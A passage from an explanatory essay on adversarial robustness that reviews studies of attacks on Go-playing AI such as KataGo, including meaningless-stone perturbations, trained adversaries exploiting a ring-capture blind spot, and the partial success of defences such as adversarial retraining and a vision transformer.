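Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, therefore looked for changes that don't matter rather than changes that people don't notice. They called an added stone meaningless if it barely changed the chance of winning, as estimated by a strong program that searched further ahead than the one under attack. Some attacks on text similarly replace a word with a synonym, such as "terrible" with "awful".

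The attack added one black and one white meaningless stone to positions from recorded games. It succeeded more than 90% of the time against networks that chose moves without looking ahead. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, examined 50 continuations before each move and still chose a losing move in 58% of the games. In one position, it saved four of its own stones instead of capturing a more valuable group. Amateur players checked a sample of the attacks and judged that 90% had led to an obviously inferior move.

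There are at most about 130,000 ways to add two such stones, which amounts to 17 bits of choice. If the attacker can also choose among a few hundred moments in the game, that adds about 8 more bits. Two changes are far fewer than the 58 that Talagrand's bound would require for 361 independent values. So an attacker can cause serious errors without making tiny changes, using gradients or having thousands of bits to choose.

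The altered positions may look ordinary, but the moves leading to them are unusual. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, point out that KataGo's network also takes the recent moves as input, and that these now imply KataGo has just played a poor move. A strong program would rarely reach a position that way.

### Beating a superhuman program

Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by training an adversary to play whole games, by the normal rules, against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could use KataGo's network to evaluate any position but had no access to the network's weights or gradients. Training it took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

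The adversary won 97% of its games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough by the researchers' estimate to make KataGo much stronger than any human player. It still won 72% when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move. The adversary loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by luring it into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% until shortly before the capture. A human expert learned the trick from the game records and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

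In these games, as with the panda, a system that is extremely good on average fails on inputs that people handle easily. Like the attacks on simulated robots, though, the games aren't adversarial examples in the narrow sense.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary almost stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games against the new version when that version searched 4,096 positions per move. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested later versions of this defence and two others. One alternated for nine rounds between training a new adversary and retraining KataGo against it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly.

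| Defence | Positions examined per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training from ring positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training from ring positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of retraining, last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of retraining, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Separately trained adversary, with more search by KataGo | 4,096 | 4% |
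| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made KataGo harder to beat, but none stopped every new attack. After nine rounds, KataGo reliably beat all the earlier adversaries, and the separately trained adversary rarely won once KataGo searched further. That adversary, however, had used less than 5% as much computation as the defence. Most of the successful adversaries used another version of the ring. One used a different trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position.

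### Unusual positions or many dimensions?

The Go results fit the shift explanation fairly well. KataGo learned mainly by playing itself, and large rings are rare in such games. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the errors, because it does little to make a program explore blind spots that its opponent shares. Training on particular rings also fixed most of the errors on those rings.

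Unfamiliar play alone wasn't enough to beat KataGo reliably, though. Wang and colleagues tried several simple, fixed strategies, and none worked well against a version they had patched to stop it from ending games too early. As with the simulated robots, a shift did serious damage only when an attacker had searched for a harmful one.

High dimension could matter in Go because it allows so many positions, but not because thousands of tiny changes add up, since each move changes the board by a whole stone. The vision transformer even misjudged rings on an 11 by 11 board, which has a third as many points as the full board. But the full board allows about 10¹⁷² positions, far more than any program could encounter in training. A network can therefore learn to handle one ring and still fail on a slightly different one, much as adversarial training can miss the gaps between training points.

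Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, but finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as the retraining. They also found that training against one kind of ring helped little against the next. To people, the different rings pose much the same problem, so something about how these networks generalise must explain the poor transfer.

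A model can therefore be vulnerable even if its inputs aren't continuous. Imperceptible changes don't strictly require continuity either, since the 256 levels of an ordinary picture are fine enough. They require only small steps between allowed values. Rounding pixels to black or white helps so much on MNIST because it rules out faint changes. Gradients make the search easier, but attackers have managed without them. The joint argument could drop the word "continuous" from its third premise and require only that the attacker has many possible changes whose effects the training data never constrain. For the panda, those changes must also be too small to notice.
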